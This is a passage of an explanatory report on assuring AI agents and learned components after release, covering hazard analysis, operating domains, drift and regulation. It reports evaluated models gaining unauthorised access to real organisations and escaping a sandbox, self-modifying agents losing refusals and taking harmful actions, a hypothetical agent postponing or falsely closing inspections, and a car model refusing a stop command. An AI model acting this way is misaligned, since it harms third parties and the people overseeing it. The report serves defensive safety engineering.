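The last condition has to count from the last completed inspection, not from the date currently booked. If technicians last inspected the pump on 3 May, the latest permitted date is 1 August. If the agent could instead add 30 days to the booked date each time, it could postpone the inspection forever while meeting the condition at every change.

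The check also fails if the agent can write the completion record, because it could then mark the pump as inspected and restart the 90-day period. Only technicians should have permission to write that record.

These conditions cover postponements, but they cannot catch an inspection that the agent never books, because there is no command to check. Catching that needs a separate timer, which could alert the manager when 80 days have passed without a completed inspection. The figures of 100 °C and 90 days are also operating assumptions, which engineers have to justify from the pump's history.

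### STPA applied to an AI tool

Language models can also draft hazard analyses, but the tool built around the model can introduce its own errors. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and applied STPA to it. Their control structure includes the language model, the programs that check its output, and the engineer who can override those checks. One hazard is that the tool emails a report that has known errors. The code enforces the resulting constraint by blocking the email until the checks find no errors or an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

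For each command, the tool creates four empty entries, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a type. However, the model also writes the control structure, and a command missing from that structure gets no entries.

Tetteh and colleagues tested whether the tool would find its own safety rules when it analysed its own design. With two strong models, it found all 8 rules for the machinery around the model and 18 of the 21 rules for the analysis itself. With two weaker models, it found 3 and 12. A program scored the results by searching for characteristic wording, so these figures show whether the analysis mentioned a rule, not how well it covered it.

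They also tried 20 hostile prompts that they had not used when writing the rules. Adding the 21 rules to the model's instructions raised the mean safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. In an earlier test, stronger instructions seemed to make the tool cover every rule, but this effect disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings. In the repeat, the tool mentioned the most hazards of AI tools when it had no rules.

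### Thirty spoken commands in a car

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) observed several unsafe control actions of the kind STPA is used to identify when they tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program for controlling a car by voice, in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. In Talk2Drive, a speech recogniser transcribes what the driver says, a language model chooses a command, and a script carries it out.

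The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop microphone for each of four language models. Ten commands were about motorway driving, ten about intersections and ten about parking. The last column below shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during the longest delay.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
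| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105.1 s | 1.5 km |

Even the shortest of these maximum delays is several times the 1-second response time that the robot vehicle's designers assumed for braking. A command may also become dangerous before the car carries it out. The program could discard commands that arrive late, which would prevent a lane change 105 seconds after the request. But if it discards "stop", the car keeps going, which is also unsafe.

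Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for this use. They base this on tests of Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a second Gemini model, which was so slow that they abandoned its test. The conclusion may therefore not hold for faster reasoning models.

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose to stop. Developers train models to refuse some requests for safety reasons, but in a car a refusal can itself be dangerous.

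Speech recognition was a separate source of error. Its average word error rate ranged from 9% to 17% across the four runs, and in the worst case there were more errors than words spoken. In the Claude run, it returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose a lane change to the left. An ordinary program could have rejected the empty text before it reached the model. The researchers spoke the commands again for each model, so some of the differences between models come from the recogniser.

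The models chose the same script as a simple keyword program for 57% to 70% of the commands. This agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because the keyword program answers "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane. The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but Feakins and colleagues don't claim to know how often. If a model made no dangerous mistakes in 30 independent commands, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

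### What an agent's operating domain would list

A camera component's ODD lists conditions such as fog and glare. For the maintenance agent, the list would look more like this:

| Entry | Example | Can a program check it during operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Changing pump inspection dates | Partly, because it can read a form but has to interpret a request in free text |
| Tools | The maintenance database and the calendar | Yes, by comparing each tool call with a list |
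| Data sources | Signed temperature readings less than an hour old | Yes for origin and age, but not for truth |
| Permissions | May change dates but not completion records | Yes, by attempting a forbidden change on a test record |
| Network state | Can reach the plant's database and nothing else | Yes, by attempting other connections |
| Availability of a human | The manager answers within 10 minutes | Partly, because it can time the answer but not tell how carefully the manager read the question |

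A language model that decides whether a task belongs on the list can miss tasks that don't. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, cite a test in which leading models failed to notice 12% of requests outside their domain, and 71% when the testers disguised the requests. A form with fixed choices is less convenient for the manager but much easier to check.

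Bensalem and colleagues also propose that an agent's permitted freedom should shrink as conditions get worse. This freedom consists of a level of autonomy, a set of permitted actions and a maximum time before the next checkpoint. For example, if the manager stops answering, the agent could still be allowed to read the database but not to change it.

### Reliability profiles for financial agents

Banks have a similar problem, because each describes its agents in its own terms. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent. It states how autonomously the agent acts, its ODD, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and what controls contain it.

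The profile applies to one deployment, which includes the model version, the tools, the passwords and permissions, and the surrounding software. The same model therefore needs one profile for read-only access and another for access to live accounts. A failed safety requirement blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is high.

Each part of the profile is a claim that evidence can refute:

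| Claim | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|
| A person reviews every important action | Logs show that the person approves requests by reflex |
| The agent works only in its domain | The agent continues after conditions leave the domain |
| The agent can take only the listed kinds of action | Its permissions allow others |
| Certain controls contain it | A control is in the documents but missing from the running system |

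The first row gives a way to examine the human's attention, which the ODD table could only partly measure. A manager who approves 200 changes in a row, each within 2 seconds, is unlikely to have reviewed them.

A profile has one of three levels. At level 1, the institution asserts the claims from its own records. At level 2, it tests the agent in the environment where it works, and at level 3, a qualified outsider runs the same tests.

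Profiles become harder to maintain when staff create many agents. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on one platform. They propose a separate profile for such a platform, stating the most that any agent on it can do. If one agent exceeds that limit, every agent's profile becomes void, because a faulty permission template could affect them all.

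### Can developers certify interacting conditions separately?

Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks and illustrate them with a care robot that visits residents' rooms. Before the robot moves, one layer checks its plan against the request and the rules. Another then uses sensor data to check whether conditions are inside the ODD, and a third controls speed and force while the robot acts. Each layer has a contract that defines what the layer guarantees if its assumption holds. One layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption.

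They argue that at least three layers are needed because the necessary information arrives at three different times. A check made before the robot sets off can't account for who will be in the corridor. This is a good reason for checking at several times, but the proof is weaker than the title suggests. A single program that performs the three checks in order counts as three hidden layers, so it can't serve as a counterexample.

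They list five dimensions of the ODD: physical, perceptual, contextual, governance and social. They say these may interact, but treat each as "independently certifiable" when deciding whether conditions are inside the domain. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can fail.

Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 m/s and takes half a second to react. It brakes at 1.5 m/s² on a dry floor and 0.6 m/s² on a wet one. Its camera detects a person 4 metres away in good light and 2 metres away in dim light.

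| Floor and light | Distance needed to stop | Distance at which it detects a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, good light | 1.5 m | 4 m | Stops in time |
| Dry, dim light | 1.5 m | 2 m | Stops in time |
| Wet, good light | 2.6 m | 4 m | Stops in time |
| Wet, dim light | 2.6 m | 2 m | Hits the person at about 0.9 m/s |

A team that checked wet floors only in good light and dim light only on dry floors would approve both conditions, and the robot would hit someone on a wet floor in dim light. Setting a separate speed limit for each condition doesn't prevent the collision. The same calculation gives a limit of about 1.8 m/s for dim light on a dry floor and 1.9 m/s for a wet floor in good light. Bensalem and colleagues use the strictest of the limits from their layers, which here would be 1.8 m/s, but the robot has to stay just under 1.3 m/s to stop in time when both conditions occur.

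The team could certify each dimension under the worst permitted values of all the others. This is safe, but it holds the robot below 1.3 m/s even on a dry floor in good light. A rule that sets the speed from floor and light together would waste less time, but the team would then have to certify the two dimensions jointly.

Bensalem and colleagues do allow for interaction between the layers. They multiply the probability that the first layer's guarantee holds by the probability that the second's holds given that the first's does, and so on. With their illustrative figures, the robot is safe with probability 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. This formula is exact, but the 0.94 depends on both the second layer and which plans the first layer lets through, so a team that changes the first layer has to measure the second again.

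Another of their formulas is wrong and overstates safety. It should give a lower bound on the probability of safety, but its result, 0.830, is higher than the exact value of 0.826 that they calculate from the same figures. The formula leaves out the 0.4% of cases in which all three layers fail together. The figures used to calculate 0.826 and 0.857 also can't describe the same robot, because both formulas are exact and would then give the same result.

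Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a method for estimating all these probabilities from an agent's records, because each step depends on the ones before it. They call the formulas a target for certification and say that teams cannot yet use them as certificates.

### An isolation that nobody had verified

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had reached real organisations during security tests. The tests depended on the agents' operating domain having no internet connection, but it had one.

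Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. The testing company Irregular provided the environment. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had contacted two of these organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

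OpenAI reports that its models also had unintended internet access in tests run with Irregular, although they had been told they had none. One fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that access was "unintentionally made available" and that some models then acted against real systems. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that Meta had an incident involving the same testing company.

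Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The problem was therefore a common-cause failure across companies that might have seemed to be testing independently. Irregular's chief executive later said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

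A connection test before each run could have revealed the error. A program on the test machine tries to reach several outside addresses by every available route, and the run starts only if all attempts fail. The testers should also run the program on a machine with internet access to confirm that it can detect a connection. For fictional targets, they can use names ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet.

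Looking for the consequences afterwards is much less efficient. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find the six. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

The agents' own judgement was not a reliable safeguard. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already gained access. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though this is a company's judgement of its own product. Anthropic was discussing an outside review with the evaluation organisation METR.

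The false statement in the instructions was an operating assumption that nobody had verified, and it probably made matters worse because the models used it to interpret what they found. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the instructions had said they had internet access.

A connection test would not have prevented a related incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. The test environment was isolated, but the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Detecting such an escape requires monitoring the network throughout the run. Monitoring will also matter if testers deliberately allow some access. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports that Irregular considers such access necessary for testing these abilities fully.

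In the terms Hsu and colleagues propose, a level 1 profile could have repeated the mistaken claim of isolation, because it relies on the institution's own records. A level 2 profile would have required a test in the actual environment. SC Media adds that testers should record the configuration used for every run, so that if they discover a faulty setting months later, they can tell each customer which results it affected.

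## Which safety assumptions fail when the component or its surroundings change?

Road tests, alarm thresholds and hazard analyses are all based on the system as it was when engineers finished their work. To know whether this evidence still applies, engineers keep safety-critical systems under configuration control, recording the exact version of every part and approving each change beforehand. This works well for a pressure valve, which stays much the same until somebody replaces it. A learned component can change in more ways, and so can its input data.

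| What changes | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The world | A plant buys a new type of pump | The test data represent the conditions of use |
| The model, because the developer replaces it | A company updates its driving software every month | The test results describe one fixed item |
| The component, because it learns during operation | An agent saves notes on what worked and follows them later | The hazard analysis still describes the system |
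| The inputs, because of the component's own actions | An agent postpones inspections, so technicians report fewer faults | The monitor's calibration data resemble what it will receive |

One change can break several assumptions. For instance, a new type of pump also makes the alarm thresholds for the old pumps doubtful. Some changes are easier to notice than others. A software update leaves a record because somebody has to install it, but the weather changes without anyone taking such a step, and an agent may save a note without asking.

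### How much worse can a component get when the world drifts?

According to the National Academies, the data after release may differ from the training data because the training data did not cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), a simulation differed from reality, or rare cases became common. Training tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones, so errors increase when the mix of cases changes. This often happens when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it at a hospital that treats mainly military veterans or people from rural areas.

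Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error under new conditions for components that answer yes or no:

e<sub>new</sub>(h) ≤ e<sub>old</sub>(h) + ½·d + λ

Here h is the trained component, and e<sub>old</sub> and e<sub>new</sub> are its error rates under the old and new conditions. The divergence d measures how different the two sets of inputs are for this type of model. Any two models of the type disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. Half of d is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair of models. The joint-error term λ is the lowest total that a single model of this type could reach by adding its error rates under the old and new conditions. The proof takes three steps, with h* as the model that reaches this lowest total:

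1. When h is wrong about a new input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So e<sub>new</sub>(h) is at most e<sub>new</sub>(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs.
2. That rate is at most ½·d higher than their rate of disagreement on old inputs.
3. On old inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most e<sub>old</sub>(h) + e<sub>old</sub>(h*).

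Adding these up gives the formula, because e<sub>old</sub>(h*) + e<sub>new</sub>(h*) is λ. A pedestrian detector that was wrong on 2% of the old pictures is wrong on at most 10% of the new ones if ½·d is 7% and λ is 1%.

A team can estimate how different the inputs are without labels by training a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. If that model always succeeds, ½·d is 100% and the limit doesn't rule out any error rate. For example, a detector may work equally well in snow, but because snow is easy to recognise, the formula would still allow it to fail on every picture.

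The estimate also needs an allowance for chance. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using simple models with 1,600 features based on words and word pairs. At 95% confidence, their formula would add 86 percentage points to the limit for such a model, even with a million unlabelled examples from each set of conditions. They found the measured distance useful for comparisons, though they did not use the limit to predict actual error rates. The more a product category differed from clothing by this measure, the more errors a model trained on that category made on clothing reviews.

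The joint-error term, λ, is the harder problem. Suppose a plant's old pumps ran safely between 85 and 95 °C, but the new ones are close to failure in that range. Readings in the range make up 8% of the data both before and after the change, and the overall distribution of readings stays the same, so d is zero and an out-of-distribution detector has nothing to detect. Yet a component that made no mistakes with the old pumps is now wrong 8% of the time. λ is 8% because any model that sees only the temperature must be wrong about those readings for either the old pumps or the new ones.

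Estimating λ requires correct answers for the new conditions. Ben-David and colleagues note that a team with enough of these answers would not need to adapt the old component. They left λ out of their calculations because one model can probably judge reviews of any product. A safety team can't make the same assumption about pumps, so it has to keep labelling new data. If the component gets 300 randomly chosen new inputs right, the road-test formula gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%, regardless of how it performed under the old conditions. This result applies only to the period the inputs came from.

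### An alarm threshold that follows the data

Split conformal prediction's guarantee also holds only while new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) removes this assumption by adjusting the calculation after every result.

Their method can give a range for a number that will soon be known, such as a bearing's temperature one minute from now. The team chooses how often the true value may fall outside the range, for example α = 10%. The method calculates each range from a working value α<sub>t</sub>, which it then corrects:

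α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ·(α − err<sub>t</sub>)

Here err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ is 0.005 in the experiments, so a miss lowers α<sub>t</sub> by 0.0045 and widens the next range, while a hit raises α<sub>t</sub> by 0.0005 and slightly narrows it. One miss and nine hits cancel out, so the miss rate settles at 10%.

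Gibbs and Candès prove that after T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most:

(max(α<sub>1</sub>, 1 − α<sub>1</sub>) + γ) / (T·γ)

With a starting value of 0.1, this equals 181/T, so the average is within 1 percentage point of the target after 18,100 predictions. The proof requires no assumptions about how the data change. If α<sub>t</sub> falls below 0, the range includes every possible number, so a miss is impossible and α<sub>t</sub> rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and a miss is certain. Because α<sub>t</sub> can't move far beyond these limits, the long-run miss rate has to match the target.

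They tested the method on share price volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed setting failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target. But they measured this over windows of 500 trading days, about two years. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

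At one prediction a minute, the pump receives 525,600 predictions a year, and the guarantee puts the yearly miss rate within 0.03 percentage points of 10%. This matters for safety because the guarantee can hold even when all 60 predictions in an hour miss, which changes the yearly rate by only about 0.01 points.

Suppose the plant treats each miss as an alarm, and the bearing loses its oil and heats up so fast that every finite range misses. From the starting value of 0.1, 23 misses in a row push α<sub>t</sub> below 0. The range then includes every temperature and the alarms stop. They soon return at about one every ten minutes, the same rate as for a healthy bearing, because the method has adapted to the emergency. A larger γ makes the method follow real changes faster, but with γ = 0.05 the alarms would first pause after three misses. The plant therefore also needs a limit that never adapts,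 such as a shutdown at 120 °C.

The method also needs the true value after each prediction. For a temperature prediction, a thermometer provides it a minute later. When a camera monitor flags an unfamiliar image, someone has to look at it to decide whether the alarm was false, so readjusting the threshold requires new labels.

### Fifty-five weeks of evidence for a one-month version

In road tests, the developer may replace the software before the test is finished. In RAND's example, a driverless car needs to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would take 55 weeks to cover that distance. If the company updates the software every month, each version drives only about 22 million miles, too few to show directly that it is that safe.

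Those 22 million miles show very little about deaths. A car exactly at the permitted death rate would have a 79% chance of completing them without a death. At 95% confidence, they show only that the death rate is less than about 13 times the permitted rate. Injuries are common enough to provide direct evidence. By RAND's figures, this requires 3.9 million miles, which the fleet drives in less than a week.

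If developers stopped updating the component, their existing safety evidence would still apply to it, but the system would not necessarily stay safe. The National Academies conclude that when new kinds of objects appear on the road, developers have to collect data on them and retrain. Some updates also fix known dangers, and a company that knows its cars drive past stopped school buses should not wait 55 weeks to correct this.

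### What carrying evidence over assumes

Whether miles driven with earlier versions still count for the current one depends on what the team is willing to assume. Developers can argue that they do because this month's version is almost the same as last month's.

The simplest approach is to add up the miles of all versions. If nobody dies in 55 weeks, the team can conclude that the average death rate of the 13 or so versions is below the limit. The latest version's rate could still be far above the limit if the other versions were very safe, because its own miles still exclude only rates more than 13 times the limit. The team therefore has to assume that the latest version is no worse than the average of its predecessors.

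A more cautious team could count each old mile as only part of a new one. With 275 million old miles and 22 million new ones, each old mile would have to count for about 92% of a new mile to reach the target. The team would need other evidence to justify that percentage, because the old miles contain no information about the new version. Betschinske and colleagues advised against using such prior knowledge until there is an agreed method.

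The team can also run both versions on the same recorded drives and examine only the moments when they behave differently. The new death rate is then limited by:

r<sub>new</sub> ≤ r<sub>old</sub> + c·q

Here c is the number of differences per mile, and q is the probability that a difference causes a death. Suppose the old version's death rate is half the permitted one, and the two versions differ once every 1,000 miles. The new version stays within the limit if no more than one difference in about 183,000 is fatal. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would have to sample about 550,000 differences and find none fatal. At one difference per 1,000 miles, that requires about 550 million miles of recordings.

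This comparison doesn't reduce the number of miles, but it can save time, because many computers can replay the same recordings at once for each new version. In return, the team makes further assumptions:

- The recordings represent today's traffic.
- The simulation correctly predicts what happens after the new version departs from the recording. Other drivers in the recording reacted to the old version, so the simulation has to invent their reactions to the new one.
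- The team has not adjusted the new version to these particular recordings.

The last assumption becomes harder to defend with every release. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing the test, and a company submits 12 unsafe versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46%, assuming the tests are independent. If developers study the failures and fix only those, the recordings become training data and provide less evidence about other situations. Some recordings should therefore stay hidden from the developers, and the team has to replace them regularly.

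Engineers who maintain ordinary software can reduce the work by tracing what a change affects. If they alter the code for the windscreen wipers, they can often show that the braking code does not depend on it. A similar argument is much harder to make for a learned component, because retraining can alter every number in it. Even a deliberate improvement can affect other situations. Waymo, for example, linked its school-bus error to features that keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles.

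### The X-15 accident

Engineers used components that change during operation long before machine learning became common. The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had a controller, the MH-96, that adjusted itself in flight. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) explains how it worked.

A controller's gain determines how strongly it responds to an error in the aircraft's motion. Control surfaces have much more effect in dense air than in thin air, so one fixed gain can't suit both. If the gain is too high, the controller overcorrects and the aircraft oscillates. The MH-96 controller monitored its own output for oscillations with a period of about two seconds. It lowered the gain when they became too strong and raised it otherwise, so the gain stayed as high as stability allowed.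 The pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two.

An X-15 crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The accident began with a new experiment on the wing, according to NASA (2015). The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the engineers assumed it would be safe at any altitude. In the thin air higher up, the experiment's motor produced electric arcs that disturbed the flight electronics. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but the controller then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. This prevented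 him from pulling out of the dive, and the aircraft broke apart.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by assuming that the electrical disturbance had made one control surface 80% less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and went into a limit cycle. Adams recovered from the spin, but the simulated aircraft did not. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft completed the flight. They conclude that such a controller would have made all of the X-15's flights safe. This goes too far, because they had no flight-recorder data, chose the 80% themselves, and designed the new controller specifically to handle a loss of control effectiveness.

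NASA's later review places less of the blame on the controller. Adams also received conflicting information from failing systems, and an instrument modified for an experiment did not show which mode it was in. Ground staff saw some of the problems but did not tell him because they assumed he had a better view of the situation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise stresses how the failures affected the pilot's decisions.

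Engineers had considered the limit cycle harmless when they examined the controller alone. The reviewers explained the oscillation with an older mathematical method that predicts when a nonlinear controller will oscillate. Orr warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem. When NASA reviewed the accident, it was already developing a more restricted form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. A conventional fixed-gain controller flies the rocket, and a simple adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket is far off course and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. Because the adaptive part changes so little, engineers could analyse it with established stability calculations. They also tested it on a fighter jet that flew more than 100 simulated launch paths.

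### Agents that change themselves

The MH-96 could change only a few numbers, but an agent may be able to rewrite its notes, tools and working methods, or even retrain its model, and we have no comparable mathematics for predicting the result. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how such changes affect safety. The table shows how often two agents refused requests for harmful software, first in their original form, then after improving themselves on ordinary programming tasks, and finally with a short added instruction meant to restore safety.

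| What changed | Original | After the change | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The first agent had spent three rounds repairing software and saving the strategies that worked. Its language model was the same before and after, so a record of model versions would have shown no change. The added instruction was to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself.

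The second agent used an automatic method to improve its workflow over 20 rounds. This led to a seemingly harmless change in which the agent wrote three answers instead of one, then combined or chose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this last step favoured detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful. This preference could make refusals much rarer. If each answer independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the agent refuses only when all three are refusals, the refusal rate falls to 0.363<sup>3</sup>, or 4.8%. The measured refusal rate was 5.6%. The three answers were probably not independent, so the close match may be partly luck, but choosing among several answers can weaken a safeguard even if the model stays the same.

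Retraining had a similar effect. Models that trained themselves on tasks they had invented became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. One agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

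Agents can also add tools. In 25 test cases, each agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that finds personal data in customer records and later used it, unchanged, on medical records. The tool was built on the assumption that names and phone numbers were the data to hide, which was no longer true. It left in patients' ages and postal codes, which together can identify a person. In an STPA-style hazard analysis, every new tool is a new command that nobody has examined.

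How often a team has to repeat its safety tests depends on how fast safety declines. When Shao and colleagues tested self-training models every 10 steps, safety fell gradually over 200 steps, so a team could have seen the trend. In a simulated customer-service agent with memory, safety stayed stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. A team testing every 50 rounds would have missed the collapse until round 100. Each test used only 10 questions, however, so a single answer changed the result by 10 percentage points.

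These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A plant can still put its agent's memory under configuration control by saving a numbered copy, testing the agent before letting it use new notes, and restoring the old copy if a test fails. Even a test of ten harmful requests catches a large decline. An agent that refuses only 54.4% of such requests has a 0.2% chance of refusing all ten, if its answers are independent. A smaller decline is much easier to miss, since an agent that refuses 98% would pass the same test 82% of the time.

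### When a component's actions change its later inputs

The customer-service agent's own action led to its collapse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it refunded a customer whose request was unreasonable, and the customer rated it highly. The agent saved this experience and began to associate refunds with high ratings. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have flagged this, because a high rating from a satisfied customer is an ordinary input.

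Shao and colleagues saw the same pattern in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which they gave agents memories of past experiences. None of the models acted unsafely without the memories, but leading models chose harmful actions in more than 60% of the cases with them. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. The study shows that misleading feedback can lead agents to act harmfully, but it doesn't estimate how often this will happen in practice, because the researchers wrote the memories themselves.

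The effect can also build up without any single bad decision. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps and 50 of them (5%) develop a fault each quarter. The maintenance agent inspects 500 randomly chosen pumps in the first quarter. After that, it books ten inspections for every fault found in the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Inspections | Faults found | Actual new faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 50 |
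| 2 | 250 | about 13 | 50 |
| 3 | about 125 | about 6 | 50 |
| 4 | about 63 | about 3 | 50 |

The manager sees reported faults fall by almost 90% and may conclude that the agent is doing well enough to need less supervision. A threshold that adapts to recent reports wouldn't help, because it would fall with them. Split conformal prediction doesn't apply either, because each quarter's data depend on the agent's earlier decisions and so are not exchangeable.

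In this simple case, the manager could discover the problem by dividing the faults by the inspections, which gives 5% every quarter. That works only because the agent picks the pumps at random. If it inspects the pumps it considers most likely to fail, the manager learns little about the others, including those the agent has wrongly judged safe.

The plant can avoid this by having a separate program pick 100 pumps at random each quarter for inspections that the agent can't cancel or move. Technicians should then find about five faults among them, no matter how many inspections the agent books. They will find nothing wrong on most of these visits, so a manager who wants to save money may be tempted to cancel them.

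## How do standards and regulators handle change after release?

Because a change after release can undermine earlier test results, regulators and standards bodies have to decide which changes to allow. Aviation authorities mostly forbid components to learn in operation. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts plans for changes to medical devices in advance, and the automotive standards rely on the manufacturer to monitor the component and approve each new version. None of these rules were designed for a language-model agent whose model or memory changes every week, so we can only infer what they would require of the maintenance agent.

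### Forbidding learning in operation

Aircraft engineers give each part a development assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or no effect on safety (E). *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes two limits that EASA initially sets for learned components. Developers must train them offline (before installation) by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. The components also may not contain any items at level A or B.

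The second limit depends on an accurate hazard rating. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which corresponds to level C, so a learned version of MCAS could have stayed within EASA's limit.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in operation. Its first approvals are for learned systems that are not updated after deployment.

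EASA's guidance also covers cases where a manufacturer replaces a frozen component. If the manufacturer changes the onboard computer or the development environment, it has to analyse which assurance objectives the change affects. The earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically, even if the network is the same, because converting a network trained on powerful machines to run on a small onboard computer can subtly alter its outputs.

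Retesting only the changed part is difficult. For ordinary flight software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this measure is useless for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100% coverage.

For the maintenance agent, a ban on learning would mean using one fixed version of the language model and preventing the agent from acting on new notes. If the supplier replaced the model every week, the plant would have to keep the old version or repeat the assessment each time. The agent could presumably still read new temperatures and inspection dates, since those are inputs. A note such as "postponing inspections on idle pumps worked well" changes how the agent decides, so it would count as learning. The plant would have to enforce this distinction outside the model,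 for example by letting the agent save only dates and numbers in fixed fields.

### Standards first or cases first

EASA and the FAA agree on starting with frozen components but differ in how they approve them. EASA first writes general guidance and objectives, then applies them to individual products. The FAA starts with a real product, applies existing rules where they work, and negotiates the rest with the manufacturer in a document called an issue paper.

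One of its first cases was Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function because the pilots decide whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could meet its requirements, which it did not lower for the network.

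The case shows that a learned component can get through the existing process, but it was an easy one. Developers could presumably use the old algorithm to calculate the right answer for any test input, which they can't do for a pedestrian detector. The low rating also depends on the assumption that pilots will notice and reject bad advice. Cofer works for Collins, so the paper is partly a company's account of its own success.

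The two authorities also disagree about what counts as evidence. The FAA is concerned that the planned aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, emphasises the development process over the finished component. It wants applicants to set requirements for the trained model itself and show that the deployed system meets them:

| Characteristic | Question about the trained model |
|---|---|
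| Precision | How closely does its output match the expected output in the data? |
| Behaviour | What does it do inside its ODD, and what does it do outside? |
| Expected error | How large will its errors be, statistically, in use? |
| Confidence | How good is the calculated output, as a statistical assessment? |
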